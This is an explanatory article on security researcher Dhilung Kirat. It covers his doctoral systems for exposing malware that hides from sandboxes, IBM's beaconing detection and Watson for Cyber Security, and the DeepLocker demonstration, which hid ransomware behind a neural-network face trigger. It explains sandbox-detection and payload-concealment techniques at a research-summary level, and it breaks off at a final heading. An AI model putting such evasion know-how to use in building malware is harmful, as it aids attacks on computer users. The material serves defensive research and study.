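# Dhilung Kirat: security research from UC Santa Barbara to IBM Research

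## Career, collaborators and the problem of malware that hides from analysts

Dhilung Kirat is a computer security researcher at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. Much of Kirat's work concerns malware, or software designed to do harm. Kirat is best known for DeepLocker, a 2018 demonstration with the IBM researchers Jiyong Jang and Marc Ph. Stoecklin, which used a neural network (a program that learns its task from examples) to hide a piece of malware's target. Kirat's earlier doctoral research at the University of California, Santa Barbara, was on malware that hides its harmful behavior when analysts examine it, and on ways to expose that behavior.

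### From Santa Barbara to IBM

Kirat was at UC Santa Barbara by December 2011, when *BareBox*, a paper by Kirat, Giovanni Vigna and Christopher Kruegel, appeared. Vigna and Kruegel also supervised Kirat's doctorate, completed in 2015 with a 218-page dissertation, *Scalable automated evasive malware analysis*.

Kirat's supervisors, Kruegel and Vigna, were among the founders of Lastline, a company that built products to detect advanced malware. Kruegel's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as its chief scientist from February 2012 to April 2016, which covers most of the years when Kirat was publishing from Santa Barbara. VMware bought the company in June 2020. According to the home page *Giovanni Vigna*, Vigna is now a Distinguished Professor and co-director of the university's Security Lab (Seclab), and directs ACTION, a research institute on AI agents for computer defence that the US National Science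 Foundation supports. Kruegel is also still a professor at Santa Barbara and is one of ACTION's co-principal investigators, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Hespanha*.

IBM has not made public when Kirat joined the company. Its biographies give the year of Kirat's PhD but no start date, so the best available evidence is the papers. *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) lists Kirat's affiliation as UC Santa Barbara. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2016 article in IBM's research journal with Kirat, Jang and Stoecklin among its seven authors. The article is about attackers who misuse the internet's address-lookup system to communicate unseen. Kirat therefore probably moved to IBM in 2015 or 2016.

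An older IBM biography describes Kirat as a research scientist in the Cognitive Cybersecurity Intelligence group at Watson, the first IBM post on record. It lists malware analysis, security analytics and ethical hacking (attacking systems to find their weaknesses before criminals do) as research interests. The current IBM Research profile gives a new title, Senior Research Scientist, and a new group, AI Supply Chain Security. A software supply chain is the set of outside components, tools and suppliers that go into a piece of software. The current profile still lists ethical hacking, but it no longer includes malware analysis and adds supply chain security and the intersection of AI and security.

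Both biographies credit Kirat with leading the research behind DeepLocker and Watson for Cyber Security, a product that applied IBM's Watson AI to security work. However, IBM's biography of Marc Ph. Stoecklin describes him as "the research lead" behind Watson for Cyber Security. Stoecklin managed the group Kirat worked in, so both descriptions may be fair, but IBM's biographies do not specify who did which part.

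### Jang and Stoecklin

The speaker biographies for Kirat and Jang's *DeepLocker* (2018), the talk the three gave at the Black Hat security conference on 9 August 2018, list both Jang and Kirat as research scientists in the Cognitive Cybersecurity Intelligence group. Jang had a PhD in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon University and worked on software and network security. Jang later managed a Cyber Security Intelligence team, according to IBM's *Jiyong Jang*. IBM Research's *Jiyong Jang* now lists Jang as a Principal Research Scientist and the manager of AI Supply Chain Security, the group in which Kirat works.

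Stoecklin was the most senior of the three, a Principal Research Scientist and the manager of the group. According to IBM Research's *From Discovering Rock Patterns to Detecting Cyber Threats* (2015), Stoecklin joined IBM in 2006, did research at its Zurich laboratory for a doctorate from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute in Lausanne, and helped build a network traffic monitoring system that IBM later sold. Stoecklin moved to Watson in 2011, returned to Zurich in 2012, and became manager of a global team in the summer of 2014.

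The same profile gives some idea of the approach Kirat would have met on arrival. Stoecklin's team built statistical models of how the laptops and phones on a network normally behave and looked for departures from them, rather than relying on signatures, which are patterns taken from attacks already seen. Stoecklin explained that some attackers build an attack for a single organisation, and "no signature or blacklist will catch them". Most of the team held doctorates in data mining, machine learning or behavioural modelling, in areas that included malware analysis, so a new graduate who had spent years comparing the behaviour of malware samples suited it well.

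By 2022 Stoecklin headed IBM's research on AI for cybersecurity operations, as Petersen (2022) reported in *I love working with people and technology*. Stoecklin's current title is less certain. IBM Research's *Security*, an undated overview of the company's work that lists papers for 2026 conferences, names Stoecklin as a co-author of a technical note on cryptography but gives no job title.

### The Seclab and its hacking competition

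Kirat also co-wrote a paper on teaching while at the Seclab. Since 2003 the laboratory had run the International Capture The Flag competition (iCTF), in which teams of students attack one another's computers over a network while defending their own. In 2014 Kirat and seven other members described the contest and offered other universities the means to copy it. Their paper, *Ten Years of iCTF* (Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues, 2014), counts 7 teams in the first edition and 123 in 2013. The first figure is doubtful. Shellphish, the hacking group that Vigna founded and that now organises the event, gives a figure of fourteen teams for 2003 in its history, *iCTF*, though it names only seven institutions.

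Every team receives an identical virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. The machine runs several services, such as a small web forum or social network, into which the organisers have built security holes. Each team has to find the holes and close them in its own copy without breaking the services, then exploit the same holes in the other teams' copies. A team proves that an attack worked by copying a secret string, called a "flag", from the victim's machine and handing it in for points.

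Contests of this kind are rare because they are hard to run. Vigna and colleagues found only 8 among the top 50 competitions on a site that tracks them; in the other 42, each team solves puzzles alone. A live game needs a network that can withstand attacks from a hundred teams, and its services are spoiled for reuse afterward because solutions soon appear online. To address these problems, the Seclab built a software framework that generates the virtual machines and keeps score, along with a shared store of vulnerable services. According to Shellphish, the organizers promoted the framework in the 2014 edition by giving players 42 services from earlier years at once, and released it with the March 2017 edition, which was the first open to non-university teams and drew more than 280 teams.

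The paper offers less evidence for the contest's educational value. It argues that students learn mostly during the months of preparation, and cites an earlier questionnaire in which half the respondents had built their own tools for the contest. That is good evidence of effort, but a questionnaire of that sort cannot show whether the students became better at security than they would have in an ordinary course.

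One detail of the design bears directly on Kirat's research. A program called the scorebot visits every service at intervals, plants a fresh flag, reads it back and checks that the service still works. A team that could tell the scorebot's visits from those of its opponents could answer only the scorebot and collect full marks for a service that was effectively switched off. To prevent this, the organisers disguise the scorebot's connections so that they seem to come from random, constantly changing teams, and they mix in harmless dummy traffic that looks just like the real checks.

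### Malware that recognises the laboratory

Malware analysts have the same difficulty, with far more at stake. A malicious program's payload, the part that does the harm, might encrypt all the documents on a victim's computer. An analyst who receives the file wants to know what it does, and the easiest way to find out is static analysis, which means examining the file without running it. Antivirus software does this on a large scale when it compares files with signatures of known malware.

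A malware author can easily hide code, such as code that encrypts documents, from signatures and quick readings of the file by using a packer. This tool compresses or encrypts the body of the program and attaches a short routine that restores it in memory once the program starts. On disk, the file then contains only the routine and a block of what looks like random data. Packing the same program again with a different key produces a file that looks new. *Scalable automated evasive malware analysis* describes packing, encryption and other ways of scrambling code as common in real attacks, and the usual antivirus methods as easy to evade.

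A packed program still has to unpack itself to do anything, so analysts turned to dynamic analysis, which means running the program and recording what it does. They do this in a sandbox, a controlled environment that is usually a virtual machine or an emulator (software that imitates a computer's hardware). In the example, the sandbox would record the program opening one document after another and overwriting each with encrypted data, and packing would not hide this behavior.

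In 2011, Kirat and colleagues gave two reasons why virtual machines suit this work. The machines keep the malware away from the real computer underneath, and an analyst can quickly return them to a clean state for the next sample. Speed mattered because there were too many samples to study by hand. The paper cites a count by the security company McAfee of more than six million distinct malware samples in the first three months of 2011, or roughly 67,000 a day.

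But a virtual machine differs from a real one in ways that a program can check. One of the simplest checks is to read the names of the computer's devices. In a VMware virtual machine, the disk and other hardware are virtual too, and their names can reveal this. So whoever writes the document-encrypting program adds a few lines at the start that list the devices and exit if any name belongs to a virtual machine. This requires no special privileges. The check finds nothing on the victim's computer, so the payload runs, but in the sandbox the program stops at once and the analyst gets a report of a program that did no harm. Malware that checks whether it is being analysed, and hides its harmful behaviour if it is, is called evasive malware.

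The operator of the sandbox can change the device names, but the author of the malware then looks for some other difference. The attacker has the advantage, because the defender has to remove every difference that could reveal the sandbox. Kirat and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that attackers can use public sandboxes to find these differences, since anyone may submit a file, including one written purely to collect the sandbox's distinguishing marks. Private sandboxes are less exposed, but laboratories share samples, so such a file sent to a public sandbox may also run in a private one.

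*BareBox* takes the strongest position, that detecting a virtual environment "has always been and will always be possible". The evidence doesn't support a prediction about all future technology, but the paper does show that defenders had not made virtual environments undetectable by 2011. Emulator developers kept correcting the errors that exposed their systems, while other researchers had built a tool that automatically found new ones and generated thousands of working tests. For anyone running a sandbox at the time, it made little practical difference whether detection would be possible forever or only for the foreseeable future.

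A program may also do nothing malicious in a sandbox for several reasons. It may be harmless, it may need a software library that the sandbox lacks or a server that its operators have since taken down, or it may rely on random numbers and behave differently from one run to the next. It may also have detected the sandbox and be hiding its behaviour. Analysts can check for this by running the same sample in several environments, since a program that attacks in one and does nothing in another is suspicious. This fails if the sample recognises all of them as analysis environments, because it then does nothing in any of them.

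The comparison therefore needs at least one computer on which the malware can detect no signs of analysis. The natural candidate is a bare-metal machine, which runs an ordinary operating system on real hardware with no virtual machine or emulator beneath it. But bare metal lacks the isolation and quick clean-up that made virtual machines attractive. Monitoring is also a problem, because recording a program's actions in detail normally requires monitoring software on the same computer, and a program can check for that software just as it checks for device names. Without it, the analyst can see only what the malware changed on the disk and what it sent over the network.

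When Kirat finished the dissertation in 2015, tens of thousands of new malware samples arrived every day, and identifying the evasive ones was still largely manual work. The dissertation describes four systems that attempted to automate this work.

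## Doctoral research at UC Santa Barbara, 2011 to 2015

The four systems form a pipeline. SigMal sorts incoming files without running them, which reduces the work left for the slower stages. BareBox runs the remaining samples on real hardware and records their behaviour. BareCloud compares that behaviour with what the same samples do in ordinary sandboxes to identify the evasive ones. MalGene then determines which check each evasive sample used.

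The BareBox paper came out in December 2011, SigMal in December 2013, BareCloud in August 2014 and MalGene in October 2015. *Scalable automated evasive malware analysis* arranges the systems in a different order from the one in which Kirat built them, and the papers are more loosely connected than the stages of that sequence. For the BareCloud experiments, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel chose samples with Anubis, an existing sandbox, rather than SigMal, and built a new set of bare-metal machines instead of using BareBox. The published results therefore describe each stage separately.

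### SigMal: sorting files by resemblance

Much new malware is repacked old malware. Common packers use weak encryption and compression, which leave some of a file's statistical structure intact. In *SigMal* (2013), Kirat, Nataraj and colleagues measured that structure with a technique from large-scale image search.

A file is a series of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. SigMal lays the bytes out in rows of 256, treats each byte as a shade of grey, and shrinks the result to a picture 64 pixels square. It then applies twenty filters that respond to textures of different scales and directions, divides each filtered picture into 16 blocks, and records the average of each block, which gives 320 numbers. SigMal does this for the whole file and separately for each of the two sections most likely to contain code, because unrelated programs can share icons or an installer.

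SigMal next finds the file's nearest match in a collection of known malware and its nearest match in a collection of harmless software. It divides the difference between the two distances by the square root of the sum of their squares. If a file lies 0.1 from the nearest malware and 0.3 from the nearest harmless program, the result is 0.63, and SigMal labels the file malicious. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.32, the result is 0.05, and SigMal labels the file unknown.

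The main test used 1.2 million samples submitted to Anubis over three months from November 2012. SigMal compared each day's new samples with malware from the previous 30 days. With a threshold of 0.33, it classified more than half of the new samples with a precision (the share of verdicts that are correct) of 99.5%. That would cut the work of the later stages by about half. However, the team took the correct labels from antivirus products and did not score files that 30% or fewer of the products had flagged. Those files have unreliable labels, but they are probably also the hardest to classify.

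In a replay of samples from 2011, SigMal would have caught an average of 70 malicious files per day that no antivirus vendor had yet detected. Kirat and colleagues used an encoding from Jiyong Jang, who later presented DeepLocker with Kirat, to run one of the competing methods at an acceptable speed.

SigMal can recognise only malware that resembles something already in its collection, and a packer with strong encryption would erase the resemblance. The team found that most of the malware SigMal missed consisted of Windows system files with a little malicious code added, which still looked very much like the harmless originals.

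### BareBox: cleaning a real computer in four seconds

A bare-metal machine needs cleaning after every sample, and the disk is the easier part. BareBox leaves the main disk untouched and writes all new data to a second one, so it can undo a sample's changes by ignoring the data on the second disk. But Windows also keeps information about files in memory. If the disk reverts while Windows is running, that information no longer matches the disk, and data can be corrupted. The usual remedy was a reboot, which took more than 15 seconds on an ordinary computer.

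BareBox restores the memory too. Windows cannot do this itself, because overwriting all of the memory would also overwrite the tables the processor uses to find its next instruction, and the processor could not continue. Kirat and colleagues therefore wrote a small second operating system, Meta-OS, and put it in a part of memory that Windows treats as unavailable. Another part holds a saved copy of the clean Windows system. When a run ends, Meta-OS takes control of the processor, copies the saved version over the infected one, and hands control back. Windows then continues from the point at which the copy was saved, with the same programs open. Devices such as the network card hold their own state, which BareBox resets by changing their power state.

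A restore took about four seconds when it included only the necessary devices. The team then ran 100 samples for 15 seconds each. BareBox processed 2.69 samples a minute, compared with 0.85 for a system that restored the disk and rebooted, 2.57 for the virtual machine VirtualBox, and 3.74 for the emulator QEMU. At these rates, about 17 BareBox machines running day and night could process the 67,000 new samples a day that McAfee was counting in early 2011. The system that rebooted would need about 55 machines.

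The team tested whether real hardware brought out hidden behaviour in 42 samples from seven malware families known to detect virtual machines or emulators. Each sample ran for a minute on BareBox, in a VMware virtual machine and in QEMU. A monitoring program recorded system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start a process.

| Malware family | Network calls: BareBox / VMware / QEMU | New processes: BareBox / VMware / QEMU |
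|---|---|---|
| Rebhip | 346 / 10 / 55 | 9 / 0 / 3 |
| Telock | 205 / 107 / 34 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Conficker | 24 / 20 / 16 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Zlob/Zeus | 408 / 406 / 176 | 10 / 10 / 4 |
| Sdbot | 152 / 45 / 30 | 4 / 1 / 1 |
| Agobot | 50 / 48 / 3 | 50 / 3 / 1 |
| Armadillo-4 | 172 / 82 / 58 | 1 / 0 / 0 |

Kirat and colleagues reported that all 42 samples showed their true malicious behaviour on BareBox. The counts support this well for Rebhip, which did almost nothing in VMware, but less well for some other families. Zlob/Zeus behaved almost identically on BareBox and in VMware, so at most it was evading QEMU. Conficker's counts barely differ between environments. Agobot made about as many network calls in VMware as on BareBox, but it started 50 processes on BareBox and only 3 in VMware, so its evasion is visible in the process counts.

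BareBox's monitoring program is vulnerable to detection because it runs inside Windows. It hides with the same methods that some malware uses, but malware that gained the operating system's own privileges could find it by searching the memory. To prevent this, BareBox blocks new drivers from loading, but malware could notice the block.

The Santa Barbara group later applied quick restoration to Android phones. In *BareDroid* (December 2015), Mutti, Fratantonio and colleagues reset a phone in 32 seconds instead of 141. The paper lists Kirat, the sixth of eight authors, at IBM Research, so the move to IBM came no later than 2015.

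### BareCloud: measuring evasion

For BareCloud, Kirat and colleagues wanted a reference machine with no monitoring software on it, so they gave up BareBox's record of system calls and its fast restore. Instead, each bare-metal computer used a disk on a remote server, which could quickly discard a sample's changes, and the team switched the computers on and off remotely. A small program received each sample over the network, started it, and deleted itself.

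The same sample ran simultaneously in three other systems: Cuckoo Sandbox, which uses VirtualBox; Anubis, which uses an emulator; and Ether, which runs Windows on a hypervisor, a layer of software that lets most instructions go straight to the real processor. Other researchers had designed Ether to be hard to detect. All four environments had the same version of Windows XP and the same software, along with saved passwords, browsing history and documents to make them look used. The runs were simultaneous because a criminal's server may be reachable one minute and gone the next. For the same reason, BareCloud gave all four copies of the sample identical replies when they looked up internet addresses.

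BareCloud has no monitor to rely on, so it compares the disk before and after each run and lists the files and Windows settings that the sample created, deleted or modified. A separate machine records the traffic. To exclude changes that Windows makes by itself, the team ran a program that does nothing and subtracted the changes that appeared. For the other three systems, BareCloud extracts the same kind of profile from the system calls. The disk comparison misses a modified file if its size and dates stay the same. A sample could also undo its own changes, though Kirat and colleagues argued that serious harm nearly always requires either a lasting change or contact with an outside server.

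Earlier researchers had compared profiles as flat lists, dividing the number of shared entries by the total number of distinct entries. Suppose a sample creates the same 100 files on bare metal and in a sandbox but contacts a server only on bare metal. By this measure, the profiles share 100 of 101 entries and the distance between them is 0.01, although the missing contact may be the main purpose of the attack.

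BareCloud compares profiles at four levels: object type (such as file or network), object name, operation, and operation details. It calculates the share of entries that match at each level, looking only beneath entries that matched at the level above, and averages the four results. In the example, one of two types matches, which gives 0.5, and everything under "file" matches, so the other three levels each give 1. The average is 0.875, so the distance is 0.125, however many files the sample creates. The method also handles random file names better, because a mismatched name lowers the score at only one level and BareCloud ignores everything beneath it.

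This produces three distances, one between bare metal and each of the three sandboxes. BareCloud squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root to get a deviation score from 0 to 1. It flags a sample as evasive if the score exceeds 0.84. For distances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.87, so BareCloud flags the sample. For distances of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2, the score is 0.82, so BareCloud doesn't flag the sample, even though it behaved completely differently in two of the three sandboxes. BareCloud would flag such a sample only if the third distance exceeded 0.34. A sample that behaves differently in one sandbox and the same as on bare metal in the other two scores at most 0.58.

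The team chose the threshold by testing on samples it had analysed by hand, 111 evasive and 119 not. At 0.84, every sample BareCloud flagged was evasive (100% precision), but it caught only about 45 of the 111 (40.2% recall). A threshold of 0.70 would have caught more than half with precision above 98%. The flat method never exceeded 88.5% precision at any threshold.

Kirat and colleagues then applied BareCloud to 110,005 samples that reached Anubis over four months from July 2013, and it flagged 5,835. Nobody knows how many of these were really evasive, as the paper acknowledges. The perfect precision in the first test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team picked the threshold that gave that result on those same samples. Even on fresh data, zero false alarms among 119 samples would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5%, or some 2,700 false alarms in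 110,000 samples. If the first test's low recall carried over, BareCloud would also have missed more evasive samples than it found.

The more persuasive result is that 2,530 of the flagged samples made lasting changes on bare metal but none in the other three systems. Comparing only those three would have missed these samples, which is the reason to include a bare-metal reference.

By the same measure, 4,947 of the flagged samples evaded Anubis, 4,562 evaded Ether and 3,576 evaded VirtualBox. The Anubis figure is probably inflated because the team deliberately included samples that did little in Anubis. The Ether figure is surprising because Ether was designed to be hard for malware to detect. The team found that Ether used virtual disks and other devices from QEMU, so malware could recognise it by reading the device names.

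### MalGene: finding the check

To repair a sandbox, an operator needs to know how malware detected it. Kirat and Vigna's *MalGene* (2015) automated the search for the check that the malware used. It compared two system-call traces of the same sample, one from a system that the sample evaded and one from a system where it attacked. Both traces should contain the check. After it, the second trace has a long stretch of malicious activity that the first lacks, so the check should come just before the largest section missing from the first.

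Diff, which programmers use to compare two versions of a file, can miss the gap. It finds the longest series of items that appear in both versions in the same order. This works for source code, where most lines are distinctive, but Windows has only about 300 system calls, and programs repeat the common ones constantly. After a failed check, the evasive run still makes a few routine calls as it shuts down. The same calls also occur by chance within the attack, and diff will match them there if that produces more matches. In the paper's illustration, diff finds nine matches, while the correct alignment has only eight. The nine-match alignment splits the gap and doesn't show where the two runs diverged.

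Biologists have a similar problem when they align DNA sequences, which use only four letters and may be missing long sections. MalGene adapts one of their methods, Smith-Waterman local alignment, which adds points for matches and subtracts them for mismatches and gaps. Opening a gap subtracts 2 points and each call in it subtracts 0.1, so one gap of 100 calls loses 12 points while ten gaps of 10 calls lose 30. The scoring therefore favors one long gap over many short ones. Calls that start or end a process or thread count twenty times as much as others, which anchors the alignment so that the end of the program in one trace lines up with the end in the other.

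MalGene next examines the 100 events before the gap, including the comparisons the program made with the information it received. It discards events that are common in non-evasive malware and keeps the rest as a signature. One signature, which an analyst can understand at a glance, shows a sample reading the name of the computer's disk from the Windows settings and comparing it with strings such as "qemu".

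Kirat and Vigna checked the method against 52 samples they had analysed by hand. The decisive call fell within the 100 events every time, whereas diff pointed to the wrong place in more than half the cases. The finished signatures had a precision and a recall of 83%, so about one in six of their elements did not belong and about one in six of the correct elements was missing. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had tuned the alignment scores and the filter on the same 52 samples.

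They then ran MalGene on 2,810 samples and grouped the signatures into 78 clusters, which they describe as 78 evasion techniques. That number depends heavily on how similar signatures must be to share a cluster. The researchers chose a very loose setting, at which two samples could share a cluster with only about 1% of their signature elements in common. When they required identical signatures, they got 1,051 clusters. They examined a few samples from each of the five largest clusters by hand, and two of those clusters used variants of the same trick, which exploits the way an emulator handles processor errors. The clusters are still useful for deciding what to study first, since the five largest contain about 70% of the samples.

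MalGene finds only one check per sample, although malware may use several. It also needs system calls from both runs, which BareCloud's bare-metal machines do not record. Kirat and Vigna therefore had to record the malware's attacks in a repaired version of Ether, so the last stage of the pipeline went back to a virtual environment.

### Malware that waits

All of these systems except SigMal depend on the malware acting during the analysis. A sandbox has to end each run at some point, and runs in BareBox's tests lasted a minute at most. Malware that sleeps for an hour, or waits for a certain date, will do nothing in that time. In 2011 Kirat and colleagues conceded that such "logic bombs" would probably get past BareBox. Comparing environments doesn't help either, because a sample that waits on all four machines leaves four empty profiles and gets a deviation score of zero.

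The BareCloud paper describes malware that delays itself by encrypting its payload with a weak key, not storing the key, and finding it by trial and error when it runs. An analyst can sometimes shorten a simple delay, but this one is real computation and is hard to speed up. Malware can also wait for signs of a human user, such as mouse movements, which are difficult to fake on bare metal without adding software that the malware might detect. Or it can look up an internet address that does not exist. BareCloud answered such lookups to draw out more behaviour, but the answer reveals that something is wrong. MalGene does not solve the problem of delays, because a sample that makes the same calls while it waits in both systems leaves no difference to find.

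Evasion became more common after Kirat left Santa Barbara. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, ran more than 180,000 programs and found at least one evasive technique in over 40% of malware samples from 2020, up from about 30% for 2016. Checks for debuggers, which analysts use to step through a program, became more common, but checks for virtual machines declined. The decline is probably because so many companies now run their servers on virtual machines that malware loses victims by avoiding them. It weakens one argument for bare metal, which Maffia and colleagues also describe as harder to scale and monitor.

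Other researchers have targeted the hidden conditions directly. In *Malware MultiVerse*, Botacin and Grégio (2021) used symbolic execution, which explores a program's possible paths without fixing its inputs, to find the values that trigger malicious behaviour. They then patched the program to receive those values in an ordinary sandbox. In *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion*, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) had language models read the traces of samples that had quit early and write rules for skipping the checks. The method worked for 79% of 334 samples.

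One of their examples is StealC, a program that steals information and exits if the current date is later than one written into its code. Some of the rules a model wrote for StealC bypassed this check and exposed the program's contact with its operators. Skipping the check works because the rest of the program is ready to run. It would not work on the encrypted payload that Kirat and colleagues described in 2014, which cannot run without its key. Kirat later built DeepLocker around that difference.

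## Early work at IBM and the DeepLocker talk, 2016 to 2018

Kirat worked on defence at IBM before DeepLocker. The two main projects, BAYWATCH and Watson for Cyber Security, helped companies deal with attackers who might already be inside their networks.

### BAYWATCH: finding infected computers by their timing

Malware on an office computer usually needs instructions, so it contacts a server that its operators control, often at regular intervals. Security researchers call this beaconing. Beaconing is useful to look for because even a program that fools every sandbox has to contact its operators from the victim's computer. But it is hard to detect, since many harmless programs also contact a server regularly, for example to check for updates, and some attackers deliberately vary the timing.

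*BAYWATCH* (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2016) passes network traffic records through eight filtering steps that gradually remove harmless beaconing. Kirat was the sixth of seven authors. The team tested the method on five months of web traffic, more than 30 billion events, from a corporate network with over 130,000 devices.

The patent *Detection of Beaconing Behavior in Network Traffic* (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar method in detail. It lists five of the BAYWATCH authors but not Kirat. IBM filed the first version in November 2014, so the core idea probably predates Kirat's time at the company.

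The patented method pairs each internal computer with each outside server it contacted and lists the contact times. It drops servers already known to be safe. Suppose a laptop in one of the remaining pairs contacts its server every ten minutes. If the program divides a day into 1,440 one-minute slots, 144 of them contain a contact. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its regular rhythms, then shows a strong peak at ten minutes. To check that the peak is not a fluke, the program shuffles the 144 contacts into random slots and measures the strongest rhythm that arises by chance. If the real peak is higher, the program runs a test called autocorrelation, which compares the day's record with a time-shifted copy of itself. At a shift of ten minutes, nearly every contact lines up with another.

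Real traffic is messier because people switch their laptops off, and some malware makes contact every few seconds for a while and then stops for days. The method therefore repeats the analysis at several time scales, up to months. It then ranks the remaining pairs by the regularity of the intervals, the wording of the server's domain name and the server's popularity within the company. A server that half the staff contact is more likely to be sending software updates than commands to malware.

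Hu and colleagues concluded that BAYWATCH "reliably exposes malicious beaconing behavior", but it did less well in an outside test. In *MORTON* (2020), Daihes, Tzaban and colleagues ran BAYWATCH on a week of address lookups from two companies with 20,000 users. It flagged 365 pairs, and checks against VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security products, confirmed only 19% as malicious. Their own method, MORTON, flagged 77 devices, and the same checks confirmed 62%. One of BAYWATCH's false alarms was a legitimate trading tool called Gandalf, which looked up its server every two minutes.

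The comparison is somewhat unfair to BAYWATCH. Daihes and colleagues were presenting a rival method, and they seem to have tested BAYWATCH's core timing check with a simple popularity filter instead of all eight steps. BAYWATCH also found more confirmed cases in absolute terms, about 69 to MORTON's 48, though one infected device can account for several pairs. Still, regular timing by itself is clearly weak evidence of infection. When Daihes and colleagues planted artificial beacons in real traffic, the core check's false-alarm rate was at least 14.4% at every setting that detected anything. The check also did poorly on malware that spreads its contacts over several servers, because no single pair then shows the full rhythm.

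Later work still uses BAYWATCH's core check, however. *Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares BAYWATCH with a new method that also relies on shuffling, Fourier analysis and autocorrelation. In a month of university traffic, BAYWATCH found 10,841 domains with regular contacts, the new method found 13,837, and two other methods found none. These counts include all the regular traffic each method found, most of which was probably harmless.

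Kirat worked on related problems with many of the same people. Some malware avoids blocklists by rapidly moving its server between internet addresses or by constantly generating new domain names. In *Scalable analytics to detect DNS misuse for establishing stealthy communication channels*, Schales, Jang and colleagues (2016) developed two algorithms to find such domains and tested them on 50 days of lookups from a large company, totaling more than 40 billion events. In June 2017 IBM applied for another patent, this time with Kirat among the inventors. *Detecting malicious beaconing communities using lockstep detection and co-occurrence graph* (Jang, Kirat and colleagues, 2021) shifted the focus from single machines to groups that beacon together.

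### Watson for Cyber Security

Someone has to investigate the suspicious machines that a system like BAYWATCH identifies. Much of the information they need is in reports and blog posts written for people, which ordinary security software could not use. In May 2016, IBM announced that it would train Watson to read them. According to Fortune (2016), the material included research papers, news stories, textbooks and social media posts, along with data on malware, spam and software vulnerabilities from IBM's threat-sharing service, X-Force Exchange. Eight universities, including MIT and New York University, were to join the project that autumn. IBM's own library contributed 20 years of security research, according to Business Insider's *IBM's Watson has come to rescue the world*. By the product's launch in February 2017, Watson had processed over a million documents, according to IBM (2017).

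Kirat described the design in an interview with the website Chautaari. The team first built a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts, much of it extracted from written threat reports. It then developed algorithms that explore the graph to investigate a threat automatically. For example, an analyst might start with an alert about one internet address. One report in the graph links the address to a type of malware, and another links that malware to certain files. The analyst can then search the company's computers for those files.

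Analysts used Watson through a product called QRadar Advisor with Watson. According to Security Intelligence, IBM's security publication, it found malicious files, suspicious addresses and other items related to an incident, and showed how they were connected. The analyst could then pass this evidence to the people handling the attack. Dark Reading's *IBM Brings Watson Cognitive Computing To The SOC* gives an example from IBM in which a client faced attempts to break into its network. The team using Watson connected the attempts to a piece of malware, then found that malware already on the network. Because IBM was selling the product and chose the example, it is better evidence of what the product was meant to do than of how often it succeeded.

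IBM's biography credits Kirat with leading the research. Kirat gave Chautaari a more modest and specific account, describing work on the project from the early concept to the final release and "major contributions" to the algorithms and the structure of the knowledge graph. TREA, a patent database, lists among Kirat's patents a 2021 IBM patent on the "cognitive analysis of security data" through graph exploration, with Jang as the first-named inventor. Judging by its title, the patent covers the kind of search Kirat described.

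### Kirat on AI as a threat

The Chautaari interview is also the fullest public statement of Kirat's views on AI in attacks. It is undated, but Kirat spoke of Watson for Cyber Security as a finished product and did not mention DeepLocker, which suggests the interview took place in 2017 or 2018. Kirat said attackers can use the same technology as defenders to "craft, automate, and scale their attacks".

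Kirat saw adversarial machine learning as the realistic threat and dismissed "the sci fi scenario where computers suddenly become self aware". In adversarial machine learning, an attacker studies someone else's model from a distance, then alters it or exploits its blind spots. This differs from DeepLocker, where the attacker supplies the model. A brief search found no other interviews in which Kirat discusses the risks of AI at any length, and these remarks are too short to show what Kirat thinks about more capable systems.

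### DeepLocker

Malware that waits for a particular target existed long before 2018. The best-known example is Stuxnet, which US and Israeli intelligence agencies used against an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It targeted only certain configurations of one manufacturer's industrial control systems. These conditions were in the code, so analysts who obtained a copy could work out what the target was.

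DeepLocker hides its trigger condition in a neural network. Stoecklin explains the general idea in an article that IBM (2018) published on 8 August, the day before the Black Hat talk. The network's input is something the program can observe, such as a face, a voice or a location. The payload stays encrypted until the network's output for the right target provides the key. An analyst who has the program cannot simply read from it what kind of target the attack is meant for, which particular person or place that is, or what the attack will do.

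DeepLocker defeats most of the methods from Kirat's doctoral years. Running the program on bare metal does not help, because it checks for its target and not for signs of a sandbox. Forcing it past the check does not help either, because the payload is still encrypted. DeepLocker was designed to get around the bare-metal systems from Santa Barbara, which Kirat had helped to build. Stoecklin's article lists those systems among the advances that pushed attackers toward targeted malware.

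For the demonstration, the team hid WannaCry, well-known ransomware that encrypts files and demands payment, in a video-conferencing program. The program behaved normally until one particular person's face appeared on the webcam, and then the ransomware ran.

Video conferencing was a clever choice because people expect such a program to use the camera. Kirat made a similar point about the neural network. eWEEK's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat* paraphrases Kirat as saying that many applications already include machine-learning models, so a company would expect to see one. Kirat also said IBM had written custom code for the project and trained the model beforehand.

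Kirat and Jang wrote in the talk's abstract that antivirus engines and sandboxes would not detect the program. The design almost guarantees this for sandboxes, because the program does nothing harmful for a sandbox to record unless the camera sees the right face. Stoecklin made the more important claim that the trigger is "almost impossible to reverse-engineer", arguing that nobody can try every possible input to the network. That argument is reasonable, but the article reports no attempt by outside experts to break the concealment and does not name the security products the team tested.

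### Why IBM published it

The recorded reasons for the work come from Stoecklin, who wanted to warn the industry that such attacks were coming and to show that the AI tools and malware techniques needed to carry them out were already publicly available. Stoecklin also compared the work to examining a virus to make a vaccine, and promised that the talk would cover countermeasures.

Stoecklin told eWEEK that IBM had not seen attackers use anything like DeepLocker, but told Reuters that such an attack might already have taken place and would come to light in two or three years, in 2020 or 2021 (Menn, 2018, *New genre of artificial intelligence programs take computer hacking to another level*). It is nearly impossible to check whether an attack had taken place by 2018, because the evidence would look the same whether the malware had gone unnoticed or never existed.

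### How to defend against it

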